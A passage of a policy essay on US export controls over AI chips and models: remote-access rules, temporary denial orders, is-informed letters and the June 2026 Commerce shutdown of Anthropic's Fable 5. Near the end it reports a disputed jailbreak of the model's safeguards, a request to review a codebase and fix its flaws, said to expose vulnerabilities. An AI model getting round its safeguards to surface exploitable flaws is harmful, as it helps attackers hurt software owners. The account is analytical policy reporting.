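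Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and confirmed that the software could identify the country a chip was in. Eastland reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Tracking cooperative customers' chips is clearly feasible, but it is less clear how well the software would work against an owner who wants to falsify a chip's location.

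The bill is one of the three in the annual defense package, which Congress had not passed as of early December 2026. The version Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad. It would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a chip to verify a license before connecting.

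### When the chip stays put and the user is the problem

A location check cannot detect a Chinese company's use of a chip over the internet when the chip sits lawfully in a data center. The November 2026 remote access rule is meant to address such use. It requires a license when an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

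That limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It applies to the computing that restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data center. A site with 10,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the limit.

The rule also covers indirect access. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer in another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company. Data centers that already provide more than the permitted amount have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt.

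Exporters must find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If they cannot, the presumption of knowledge applies unless they resolve the doubt before shipping.

Without this presumption, BIS would have to show what the exporter knew or should have known about the data center's customers. A foreign company would hold much of the evidence, and it might take months to answer or never answer. With the presumption, BIS can show that the exporter shipped without adequate information, and the exporter then has to explain how it resolved the doubt. The rule probably saves even more time before a case begins, because an exporter that cannot get answers has a strong reason to stop the sale without an order from BIS.

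The presumption can hurt honest data centers. Some have promised their customers confidentiality, and privacy laws may restrict what others can disclose. Some rent out capacity through resellers and do not know the final user, and a small operator may lack the staff to trace the investors behind every start-up. Any of them could lose its supply of chips despite having no Chinese customers. Katten advises lenders to check borrowers' compliance, so a data center that stays silent could also have trouble getting a loan.

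Lawyers have raised two further objections, the first about BIS's authority. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power or remote use of software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently assuming that it needed new legislation.

The other objection is that BIS is applying a new reading of its rule to past conduct. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. The National Law Review criticizes this as a retroactive ban. Holland & Knight reports that BIS is urging companies that read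 the old rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. A company that thought it was complying in 2024 may therefore have to decide whether to report itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when violations are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a computer checks 1,000 shipments, 20 of which are going to a forbidden user. It catches 90% of those 20 (18 shipments) and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 lawful ones (49 shipments). Officials then run a second, independent check on the flagged shipments. This check confirms 80% of the real diversions (about 14) and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms (about 5).

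| Shipments | Diverted | Lawful | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by the screen | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Flagged but not confirmed | 3.6 | 44.1 | 7.5% |
| Never flagged | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before screening, there is 1 diverted shipment for every 49 lawful ones. The screen is 18 times as likely to flag a diverted shipment as a lawful one (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds of diversion to 18 to 49. The second check is eight times as likely to confirm a flag on a diverted shipment as on a lawful one (80% divided by 10%), so a confirmation raises the odds to 144 to 49, a probability of about 75%.

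Under the earlier cost assumptions, including $180 million of harm per diversion, a 27% probability of diversion is enough to justify a 180-day order against one firm. But if each shipment comes from a different firm, orders against all 67 would cost the 49 innocent ones $980 million. Waiting for the second check reduces that cost to $98 million but lets through 3.6 more diversions, which do $648 million of harm. Two-week holds on the 49 lawful shipments during the check add another $98 million. The total is then $844 million, still less than $980 million, so the check is worth making. Shipments that the check doesn't confirm still have a 7.5% probability of diversion, which justifies a hold if officials have something further to investigate, but not a 180-day order.

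All of this depends on the second check being independent. Suppose the screen flags a shipment because a database lists the buyer's address as a freight warehouse, and the second official checks the same database. That official will confirm false alarms about as often as real diversions, and the probability will stay at 27%. Relying on the same evidence twice can also make officials too confident that a company is innocent. In the Supermicro case, the company's auditors and the BIS officer allegedly saw some of the same replicas, so the second inspection added little to the first. A bank record or a signal from the chips would have been a better test.

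A data center's refusal to answer questions can also be used to screen for violations, but it may be a weak signal. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 data centers break the remote access rule, and that 60% of those 20 refuse to answer questions, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 110 that refuse, only 12, or about 11%, are breaking the rule. A refusal can therefore justify pausing a sale to ask more questions, but it is weak evidence for punishing an exporter.

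### How much smuggling there is

The share of the screen's flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common diversion is. It would be two-thirds if 100 of the 1,000 shipments were diverted instead of 20, and about 3.5% if only two were.

Nobody knows the true rate of diversion. The Supermicro, Hsu and October 2026 California cases together involve nearly $3 billion worth of technology, but that figure includes unproven allegations and some attempted exports, and it excludes undiscovered schemes. Infobae reports that Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant next to the computing power China already has. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its statement covered only known diversion. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000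 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

BIS could narrow that range by inspecting some shipments at random as well as those it already suspects. If it inspected 200 at random and found four diversions, the best estimate of the diversion rate would be 2%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%.

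## Temporary orders that cut a company off without a hearing

Investigators may be fairly sure that a company is diverting goods long before they can prove it. In the meantime, BIS can seek a temporary denial order, which bars the company from buying or selling items covered by the EAR. Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq quotes BIS as calling them among "the most significant civil sanctions" it can issue. The company usually learns of the first order only after an official has signed it.

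### How BIS obtains an order

Section 766.24 of the EAR, published in the eCFR as *Temporary denials*, sets out the procedure. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement presents its evidence to the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, who decides ex parte. The office must show that an order is "necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation". The Assistant Secretary may take away "any or all" of the company's export privileges for up to 180 days, so an order could cover only its trade in AI servers.

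The public order must describe the expected violation and explain why BIS acted without a hearing, although officials can leave out details that would expose an investigation, national security information or business secrets. An order depends on publicity, because a freight company in Dubai can't refuse a banned customer if it doesn't know about the ban. But publication also spreads the accusation before the accused company can respond.

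In February 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a 180-day order against Kirill Gordei and six companies. According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS accused them of telling contacts in Russia and Turkey how to get around US controls, falsifying shipping documents and moving American goods to Russia through foreign freight companies.

### What "imminent" means

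Under the rule quoted in the Gordei order (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), a violation may be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS doesn't have to know when it will occur. To show that a violation is likely, BIS can point to past conduct that was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again", rather than technical or careless. It can also say that companies need a public warning to stop dealing with the suspect.

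A temporary order can rest on conduct that is more than a year old. In June 2022, BIS issued an order against three American companies, Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype, over technical drawings for satellite, rocket and defense parts. According to Mondaq, the companies had sent the drawings to Chinese manufacturers in 2017, March 2020 and May 2021. The last transaction took place about 13 months before the order.

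There are good reasons for a test based on likelihood. BIS can rarely learn the date of a smuggler's next shipment in advance, so if it had to know that date, most orders would come too late. Investigators may also discover a scheme only after it has been running for years. And the threshold formula does not depend on how soon the violation will happen.

A high probability of another violation does not explain why officials can't hear the company first. Officials can normally skip a hearing in an emergency because there is no time for one. The rule requires BIS to give a reason for proceeding without a hearing, but it sets no separate test of urgency. Where the latest known violation is a year old, the better argument for skipping the hearing is that a warning would let the company hide evidence or rush out its remaining orders. That argument is strong against a covert smuggler and weaker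 against a manufacturer with a fixed address and many lawful customers. It no longer applies once the order is in force, because the company already knows about the investigation and can no longer trade legally. It therefore matters a great deal how quickly the company can then be heard.

### Extending an order to related parties

The Assistant Secretary can extend an order to people and firms connected to the target by ownership, control, position, affiliation or another business link, so that a banned company cannot carry on through a sister company.

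BIS included US Prototype in the 2022 order because the company shared a mailbox address with the other two and documents indicated that its president took part in the transactions. The president's involvement is much better evidence than the mailbox, since unrelated small businesses often rent boxes at the same shop.

A related party has fewer rights than the main target. It can't oppose the order or its renewal. It can appeal, but only on whether it is related to the target and whether including it is justified to prevent evasion.

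### Renewal

To renew the order, BIS must file a request at least 20 days before it expires, and normally has to send the company a copy. The company's written opposition is due seven days before expiry, or five if it has a good reason for being late. If BIS files on the last permitted day, the company has 13 days to find a lawyer, gather evidence and respond. The company usually can't demand BIS's documents. If the company asks for a hearing in its written opposition, the Assistant Secretary must hold one, normally limited to oral argument.

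This is the first hearing the company has a right to, and it comes near the end of the 180 days. If BIS lets the order lapse, the hearing never takes place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can renew an order any number of times, for 180 days each time or for up to a year if it shows a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations. The one-year option, added in August 2023, lengthened the gap between renewals of the order against Ural Airlines, a Russian carrier. BIS's *URAL Airlines JSC TDO Renewal Order* lists renewals in April 2023, October 2023 and October 2024. Annual renewals save officials work but halve the number of times a company can ask for a hearing.

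The longest-running example is the order against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2024) records that an official signed the original 180-day order on March 17, 2008. BIS has kept renewing it since. PolicyRisk's *Feds Extend Export Ban* reports that the latest renewal runs for a year from October 27, 2026, more than 18 years after the original order.

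BIS has relied on more than the evidence from 2008. It accuses Mahan and others named in the order of failing to return American-made Boeing 747s as instructed, and of obtaining or trying to obtain more aircraft and engines while the order was in force. Those are good reasons to keep restricting the airline, but they do not justify continuing to use an emergency procedure. Eighteen years is long enough to investigate and prove a violation, yet each renewal requires only a finding that another violation is likely.

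### Appeals and their deadlines

The main target can appeal at any time once BIS issues the order, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge from the US Coast Guard, which handles these cases under an agreement with BIS, normally reviews the papers without a hearing. The judge makes a recommendation to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who makes the final decision.

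| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| BIS replies to the appeal | 7 days after receiving it |
| The judge recommends affirming, modifying or vacating the order | 10 working days after the appeal |
| The Under Secretary decides | 5 working days after receiving the recommendation |

On paper, then, an appeal takes about three weeks, which is fast for a legal proceeding. The weakness is that the Under Secretary, who decides the appeal, heads BIS, the agency that sought the order. The Assistant Secretary who issued the order is also a BIS official. The judge is the only person in the process from outside the bureau, and the Under Secretary can reject the judge's recommendation.

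The standard also favors BIS. The company has to show that the finding of an imminent violation is "unsupported", and the Under Secretary can affirm the order if there is "reason to believe" it is needed. Supporters can reasonably argue that an official responsible for national security should make the final decision on an urgent restriction, and that a company can still challenge the order in court afterwards.

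Three appeals since 2023 give some idea of how the process works in practice.

| Appellant | BIS acted | Appeal filed | Judge's recommendation | Final decision | Days from appeal to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegas Touristik | June 15, 2023 | August 4, 2023 | August 23, 2023 | September 29, 2023 | 56 |
| Alexey Sumchenko | June 12, 2024 | July 25, 2024 | September 4, 2024 | September 26, 2024 | 63 |
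| Hans De Geetere | August 26, 2022 | February 11, 2026 | May 14, 2026 | May 26, 2026 | 104 |

All three took far longer than three weeks, and all three appellants lost.

**Sumchenko** is the only one of the three cases in which anyone weighed the evidence. BIS had issued an order against SkyTechnic, a Moscow aircraft-parts supplier, and a network of companies and people that allegedly bought American parts for Russian airlines. Sumchenko had owned and directed the network's three Hong Kong companies. He argued that he had given up two of them in 2022 and the third in 2023, and that BIS had no evidence he knew about the purchases.

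The decision in the Federal Register (2024) rejected both arguments. BIS produced emails indicating that Sumchenko was still the beneficial owner of two of the companies' bank accounts in September 2023, and he admitted telling a third party to pay one of them about $450,000 in February 2023. He did not dispute that the companies had broken the rules. The judge held him responsible because of his positions in the companies, without finding that he personally knew of the purchases. The judge added that, without the order, nothing would stop Sumchenko from setting up new companies to do the same.

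The bank accounts are good evidence against the claim that he had left. The point about new companies is weak on its own because it is true of almost anyone. The last transactions described in the decision were in February and March 2023, about 15 months before the order, so BIS's case rested on the likelihood of a violation rather than on a shipment about to leave.

Sumchenko waited 43 days to appeal, and both sides agreed to extend the deadlines. By the final decision, 106 of the order's 180 days had passed. Even if he had won, he would have been free of the order for only the last 74 days.

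The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Pegas Touristik, a Moscow travel company, to an existing order against the Russian airline Nordwind without warning. According to the bureau's *In the Matter of* (2023), Pegas complained on June 20, 2023, enforcement officials asked about its ownership and its links to Nordwind the next day, and the Assistant Secretary removed it from the order on June 27. BIS said the removal was to allow "additional administrative process", so it did not admit a mistake.

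Pegas appealed, asking for a ruling that would retroactively cancel its 12 days on the order. It argued that BIS should have given it notice first. The rules require notice before BIS adds a related party, except in an ex parte proceeding, and the judge pointed out that BIS had treated this renewal as ex parte. In any case, the judge could only affirm, modify or vacate an order, and no current order named Pegas. The Under Secretary agreed and dismissed the appeal, but his decision publicly confirmed that Pegas was no longer under any restriction.

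An informal complaint therefore got Pegas off the order in a week, while the formal appeal took eight weeks and did not produce the correction Pegas wanted. BIS deserves some credit for removing Pegas quickly, but it asked about ownership only after imposing the ban. If officials had asked first, Pegas might never have been on the order.

BIS accused the Belgian businessman De Geetere and his company of using false pretenses to acquire, or try to acquire, goods for prohibited users or uses. Its temporary order against them expired on February 22, 2023, and BIS did not renew it, although it later put both on the Entity List. Almost three years after the order expired, they appealed, saying that the Belgian government had recently given them new evidence. They asked for the order to be vacated, the case to be removed from public records, a public correction and their legal costs. They also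 asked for the documents behind a government affidavit and for an investigation into alleged false statements.

According to the Federal Register's *In the Matter of*, the judge recommended dismissing the appeal as moot, with no live dispute left to decide, because an expired order can't be vacated. He added that even if the order had been wrong and still in force, he could not have directed BIS to publish a correction or granted the other requests. The Under Secretary accepted the recommendation, so nobody ruled on the new evidence.

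A correction would not have removed De Geetere from the Entity List, and his evidence may have been worthless. But evidence from a foreign government can easily take longer than 180 days to arrive, and a company that obtains it after an order expires cannot use this procedure to clear its name.

The case also showed that an appeal can be delayed before its deadline starts to run. The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which had lost its funding, so the appeal received on February 12 did not reach a judge until May 6. The judge counted the 10 working days from May 6. For a company under a 180-day order still in force, almost half of the order would have passed by then.

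### How often BIS uses these orders, and how often it is wrong

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues few new temporary orders. Its *FY 2023 Annual Report* counted five new orders and 30 renewals, and called the total the highest in the bureau's history. For fiscal year 2025, an appendix to the annual report lists two new orders, 10 one-year renewals and one change of address. Renewals fell partly because BIS switched from six-month to one-year terms. BIS counted these 13 entries, along with the denial orders that followed criminal convictions, among its 53 completed administrative cases. Only 11 of the 53 were settlements with companies accused of violations.

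BIS does not publish a regular count of orders it has modified or vacated, or of requests that the Assistant Secretary refused. The 2025 appendix lists no vacated orders. The 2023 totals cover only orders issued and renewed, so they don't show that BIS dropped Pegas within two weeks of adding it. The appeals don't make up for the missing counts, because they are rare (each of the three carries the docket number 1 for its year) and two of them ended without a ruling on the evidence.

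Without those figures, nobody outside BIS can estimate how often the orders cut off innocent companies. A low number of reversals could mean that officials choose their targets carefully, or that reviewers seldom catch mistakes. BIS could check each expired order against what investigators eventually found and publish the results.

There is also little evidence on how well the orders work for chips. None of the 2025 orders involved them. All 10 renewals were against airlines, nine in Russia and one in Iran, and both new orders concerned goods for Russia. Airlines are unusually vulnerable to such bans because their planes constantly need parts and repairs. A chip can run for years without another shipment from the United States, so an order is more useful against a distributor that is still buying than against a data center that already has its servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security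 may soon test this, since it warned in its November 2026 rule on remote access that it might use "temporary export prohibitions" against foreign parties that help others evade the rule.

### Detaining the goods instead

Officials can also stop a single shipment and leave the company free to trade. According to its 2023 report, BIS detains goods that "may have been" shipped in violation of the rules and seeks temporary denial orders only in "some significant cases". In fiscal year 2023, it detained 634 shipments and issued five new orders. The annual totals don't show how many detained shipments officials later released or how long the owners waited.

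Officials can justify detaining a shipment on weaker evidence than a public ban would require. The harm to an innocent company is not trivial, since a data center waiting for servers may lose a customer, but the company can keep its other business, and officials can question it while the goods are out of reach.

US officers can detain a pallet of servers at an American airport, but once it reaches Malaysia they need help from the local government or a company willing to send it back. A smuggler who loses one shipment can also send the next through a different company, as SkyTechnic's network allegedly did with its purchases. A temporary denial order is more useful in those cases because officials can use it to warn suppliers and freight companies in many countries at once. When officials have doubts about only one shipment and it has not yet left, they can usually detain it and ask questions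 before deciding whether to seek a wider ban.

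## Letters that impose a license requirement overnight

BIS can use an is-informed letter to impose a license requirement on one company overnight, without having to accuse anyone of breaking the rules. By contrast, it uses detentions and temporary denial orders when it suspects or expects a breach.

### How a letter works

BIS sends these letters under Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports based on who will use them or how. BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy* covers nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added foreign military intelligence.

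Section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, requires exporters to get a license for anything they know is meant for the intelligence arm of the armed forces of China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. BIS can also tell a company that specific exports need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach such a user, even if the items normally need no license. Officials review the applications with a presumption of denial, so the license requirement can amount to a ban.

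| | Is-informed letter under section 744.22 | Temporary denial order |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS must find | An unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or user | An imminent violation |
| Publicity | BIS can notify the company privately | BIS must publish the order |
| Reasons | None beyond the type of risk | The expected violation, and why BIS did not hold a hearing |
| Duration | No set end | Up to 180 days, renewable |
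| Hearing or appeal in the same rule | None | An appeal at any time, and a hearing on renewal if the company asks |

BIS chooses to keep the requirement secret, since it could publish it in the Federal Register instead. The recipient can also disclose the letter, and a publicly traded company may have to.

Officials who learn of a risk from a new chip or model that no rule covers can impose a license requirement by letter the same day. They can't use a temporary denial order against conduct that is dangerous but legal, because there is no violation to prevent. Since a letter doesn't depend on a violation, a company can't protect itself from one by obeying the existing rules.

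### The Anthropic shutdown

Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model to selected organizations in April because the model could find security flaws in software, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 was the first public version, with safeguards against uses such as hacking.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the letter, and disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening |
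| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| June 26 | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, but keeps the restrictions on Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the license requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national, including its own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

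The letter was a preventive restriction. Lutnick did not accuse Anthropic of a violation, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties only for ignoring the new requirement.

The June 26 letter exempted approved organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time." Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

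### What the evidence supports

In the letter, which journalists obtained, Lutnick based the requirement on the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. He also relied on a power under ECRA to control emerging technologies. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick did not explain how foreign intelligence services would use the models.

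Both sides also agree that someone had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's case as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

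Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Their support is some evidence for that position, but the government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders can't check either account.

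Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The letter's published text supports the first point. An unnamed White House official said the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us," and Dawn reports that officials contacted the company that Friday. Anthropic may therefore have had a few hours of informal warning, but it had no written explanation to answer.

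It is also unclear how much analysis went into the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a lawmaker asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests advanced models. He did not produce the evaluation. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. If so, officials either learned something new within three days or disagreed among themselves.

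Kessler testified that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary export license applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already raised a harder version of that question in a June 18 letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. They noted that ECRA requires an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control, and asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters in general does not settle whether Lutnick could use the emerging-technology power this way. The four also asked whether other models had the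 same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restriction.

The claim that the motive was political is an inference. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Given that history, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked.

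There is also evidence against a political motive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so if it did report the flaw, it probably wasn't trying to help Anthropic's opponents. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats that request as an answer to whether officials had singled Anthropic out. It is only a partial answer, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch. Officials may have been harsher on Anthropic, or may have learned to ask earlier.

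CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by giving a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of Mythos. This is closer to the diversion risk in the letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were worried about some Anthropic partners' links to China. But worry about one partner would not explain a ban on every foreign user.

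### Does the legal ground fit the order?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals everywhere. A reasonable argument for the wider ban is that one limited to users in China would be easy to evade, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore or Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about diversion some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

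One official's explanation does not fit the legal basis well. According to Transformer, the official told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That would be a reason to keep the model from everyone, including Americans, whom export controls do not cover. Transformer infers that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting off all access, which the official's remark makes plausible but does not prove.

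It is also uncertain whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, since users never receive its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will argue that access is equivalent to a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so by analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export either. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made a similar argument in a June 23 lawsuit, though courts have limited power to review export control decisions.

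### Earlier letters to chip companies

BIS had used these letters to control chip sales for years. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS fairly regularly used them to require licenses for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, citing a risk of weapons development. Public restrictions often followed. For example, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) notes that chip companies received letters in 2022 before the broad October 7 rule on China. Nvidia received its letter on August 26, so BIS restricted the company's most advanced chips six weeks before issuing the rule.

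The same article quotes a lawyer who complains that the letters don't treat every company equally. If BIS writes to one manufacturer, its competitors can keep selling a similar product until they get letters too, and they may not know that officials consider the product dangerous. Congress has also had trouble seeing how BIS uses the letters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) includes a November 2022 request for documents about them.

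The April 2025 letter on Nvidia's H20 chip had the largest known cost. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within the existing limits. According to a securities filing (Nvidia, 2025), the government told the company on April 9 that it now needed a license to export the chip to China, citing a risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, officials said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". The restriction also covered other chips with similar data-transfer speeds, and Commerce confirmed that it applied to AMD's MI308.

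Nvidia said on April 15 that it expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and its shares fell 6%, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia's quarterly results (2025).

Three months later, in July 2025, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licenses for the H20. The license requirement stayed in place, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so permission to sell did not restore the market Nvidia had lost. The episode shows that a later change of policy can do little for a company that has already written off its stock. The reversal doesn't prove that the letter was a mistake, since officials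 may have changed their minds about trade policy and not about the supercomputer risk.

### What the speed is worth

Secrecy and speed were more useful in restricting the H20 than in restricting Fable 5. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced the chip restriction a month ahead, Chinese customers could have rushed to buy, and nobody could have recalled the chips. A letter can even stop goods that have already shipped. An older BIS text of Part 744 required exporters to halt shipments in transit once BIS informed them of a weapons-related license requirement.

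Officials had little reason to keep their concerns from Anthropic, because it wasn't a smuggler who might flee with the goods and it could switch off access at any time. A short discussion could also have exposed a flaw in the order. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Commerce did not exempt them until two weeks later.

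Whether officials should briefly consult a company before ordering a shutdown depends on how quickly the harm could grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 10% chance that a flaw would let foreign spies do $50 million of harm a day. Waiting a day for the company's answer then has an expected cost of $5 million. If an unnecessary shutdown would cost $200 million, ordering one immediately has an expected cost of $180 million (90% of $200 million). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the answer has more than about a 3% chance of preventing an unnecessary shutdown. If the harm could instead reach $2 billion a day, the expected cost of waiting a day would be $200 million, more than that of an immediate shutdown, so officials should act first and hear from the company afterwards.

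Even then, officials could give written reasons within a day or two. If they had evaluated the risk, as Kessler testified, summarizing their evaluation would have taken little extra time. The reasons can be kept as confidential as the letter, so writing them down need not show hackers how to perform a jailbreak, and officials can omit details that would reveal an intelligence source. Written reasons would also give the company something to challenge, which might make officials more cautious. That would be a drawback in an emergency, but officials who can't describe the risk even in a confidential paragraph may not understand it well enough to shut down a product.

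The Atlantic Council essay goes further and proposes that the government make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict, because it would stop officials from acting on a serious risk before anyone got hurt. The demand for new evidence also seems too strict, because a flaw that nobody has repaired is still just as dangerous after 30 days.

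An expiry date alone would be much less burdensome. The Anthropic restriction ended after 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have changed it. The H20 requirement would have expired on May 9, 2025, unless officials still believed in the supercomputer risk and renewed it. The main drawbacks are the staff time and the chance that a busy agency lets a useful restriction lapse. A company might also stall in negotiations if it expected the order to expire.

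An open-ended letter also gives the government leverage that has little to do with the original risk. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to The Straits Times. It therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, and its commitments covered future models as well as the two in the letter. Axios reported that it was not clear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns.

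A Commerce spokesman defended the department's handling of the case, saying officials had worked diligently "in just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. But the shutdown may have made American AI harder to sell. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said foreign customers would hesitate to commit to products that Washington could disable. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

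### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval of new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's statement that nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

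The framework looked less voluntary two weeks after the letter. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

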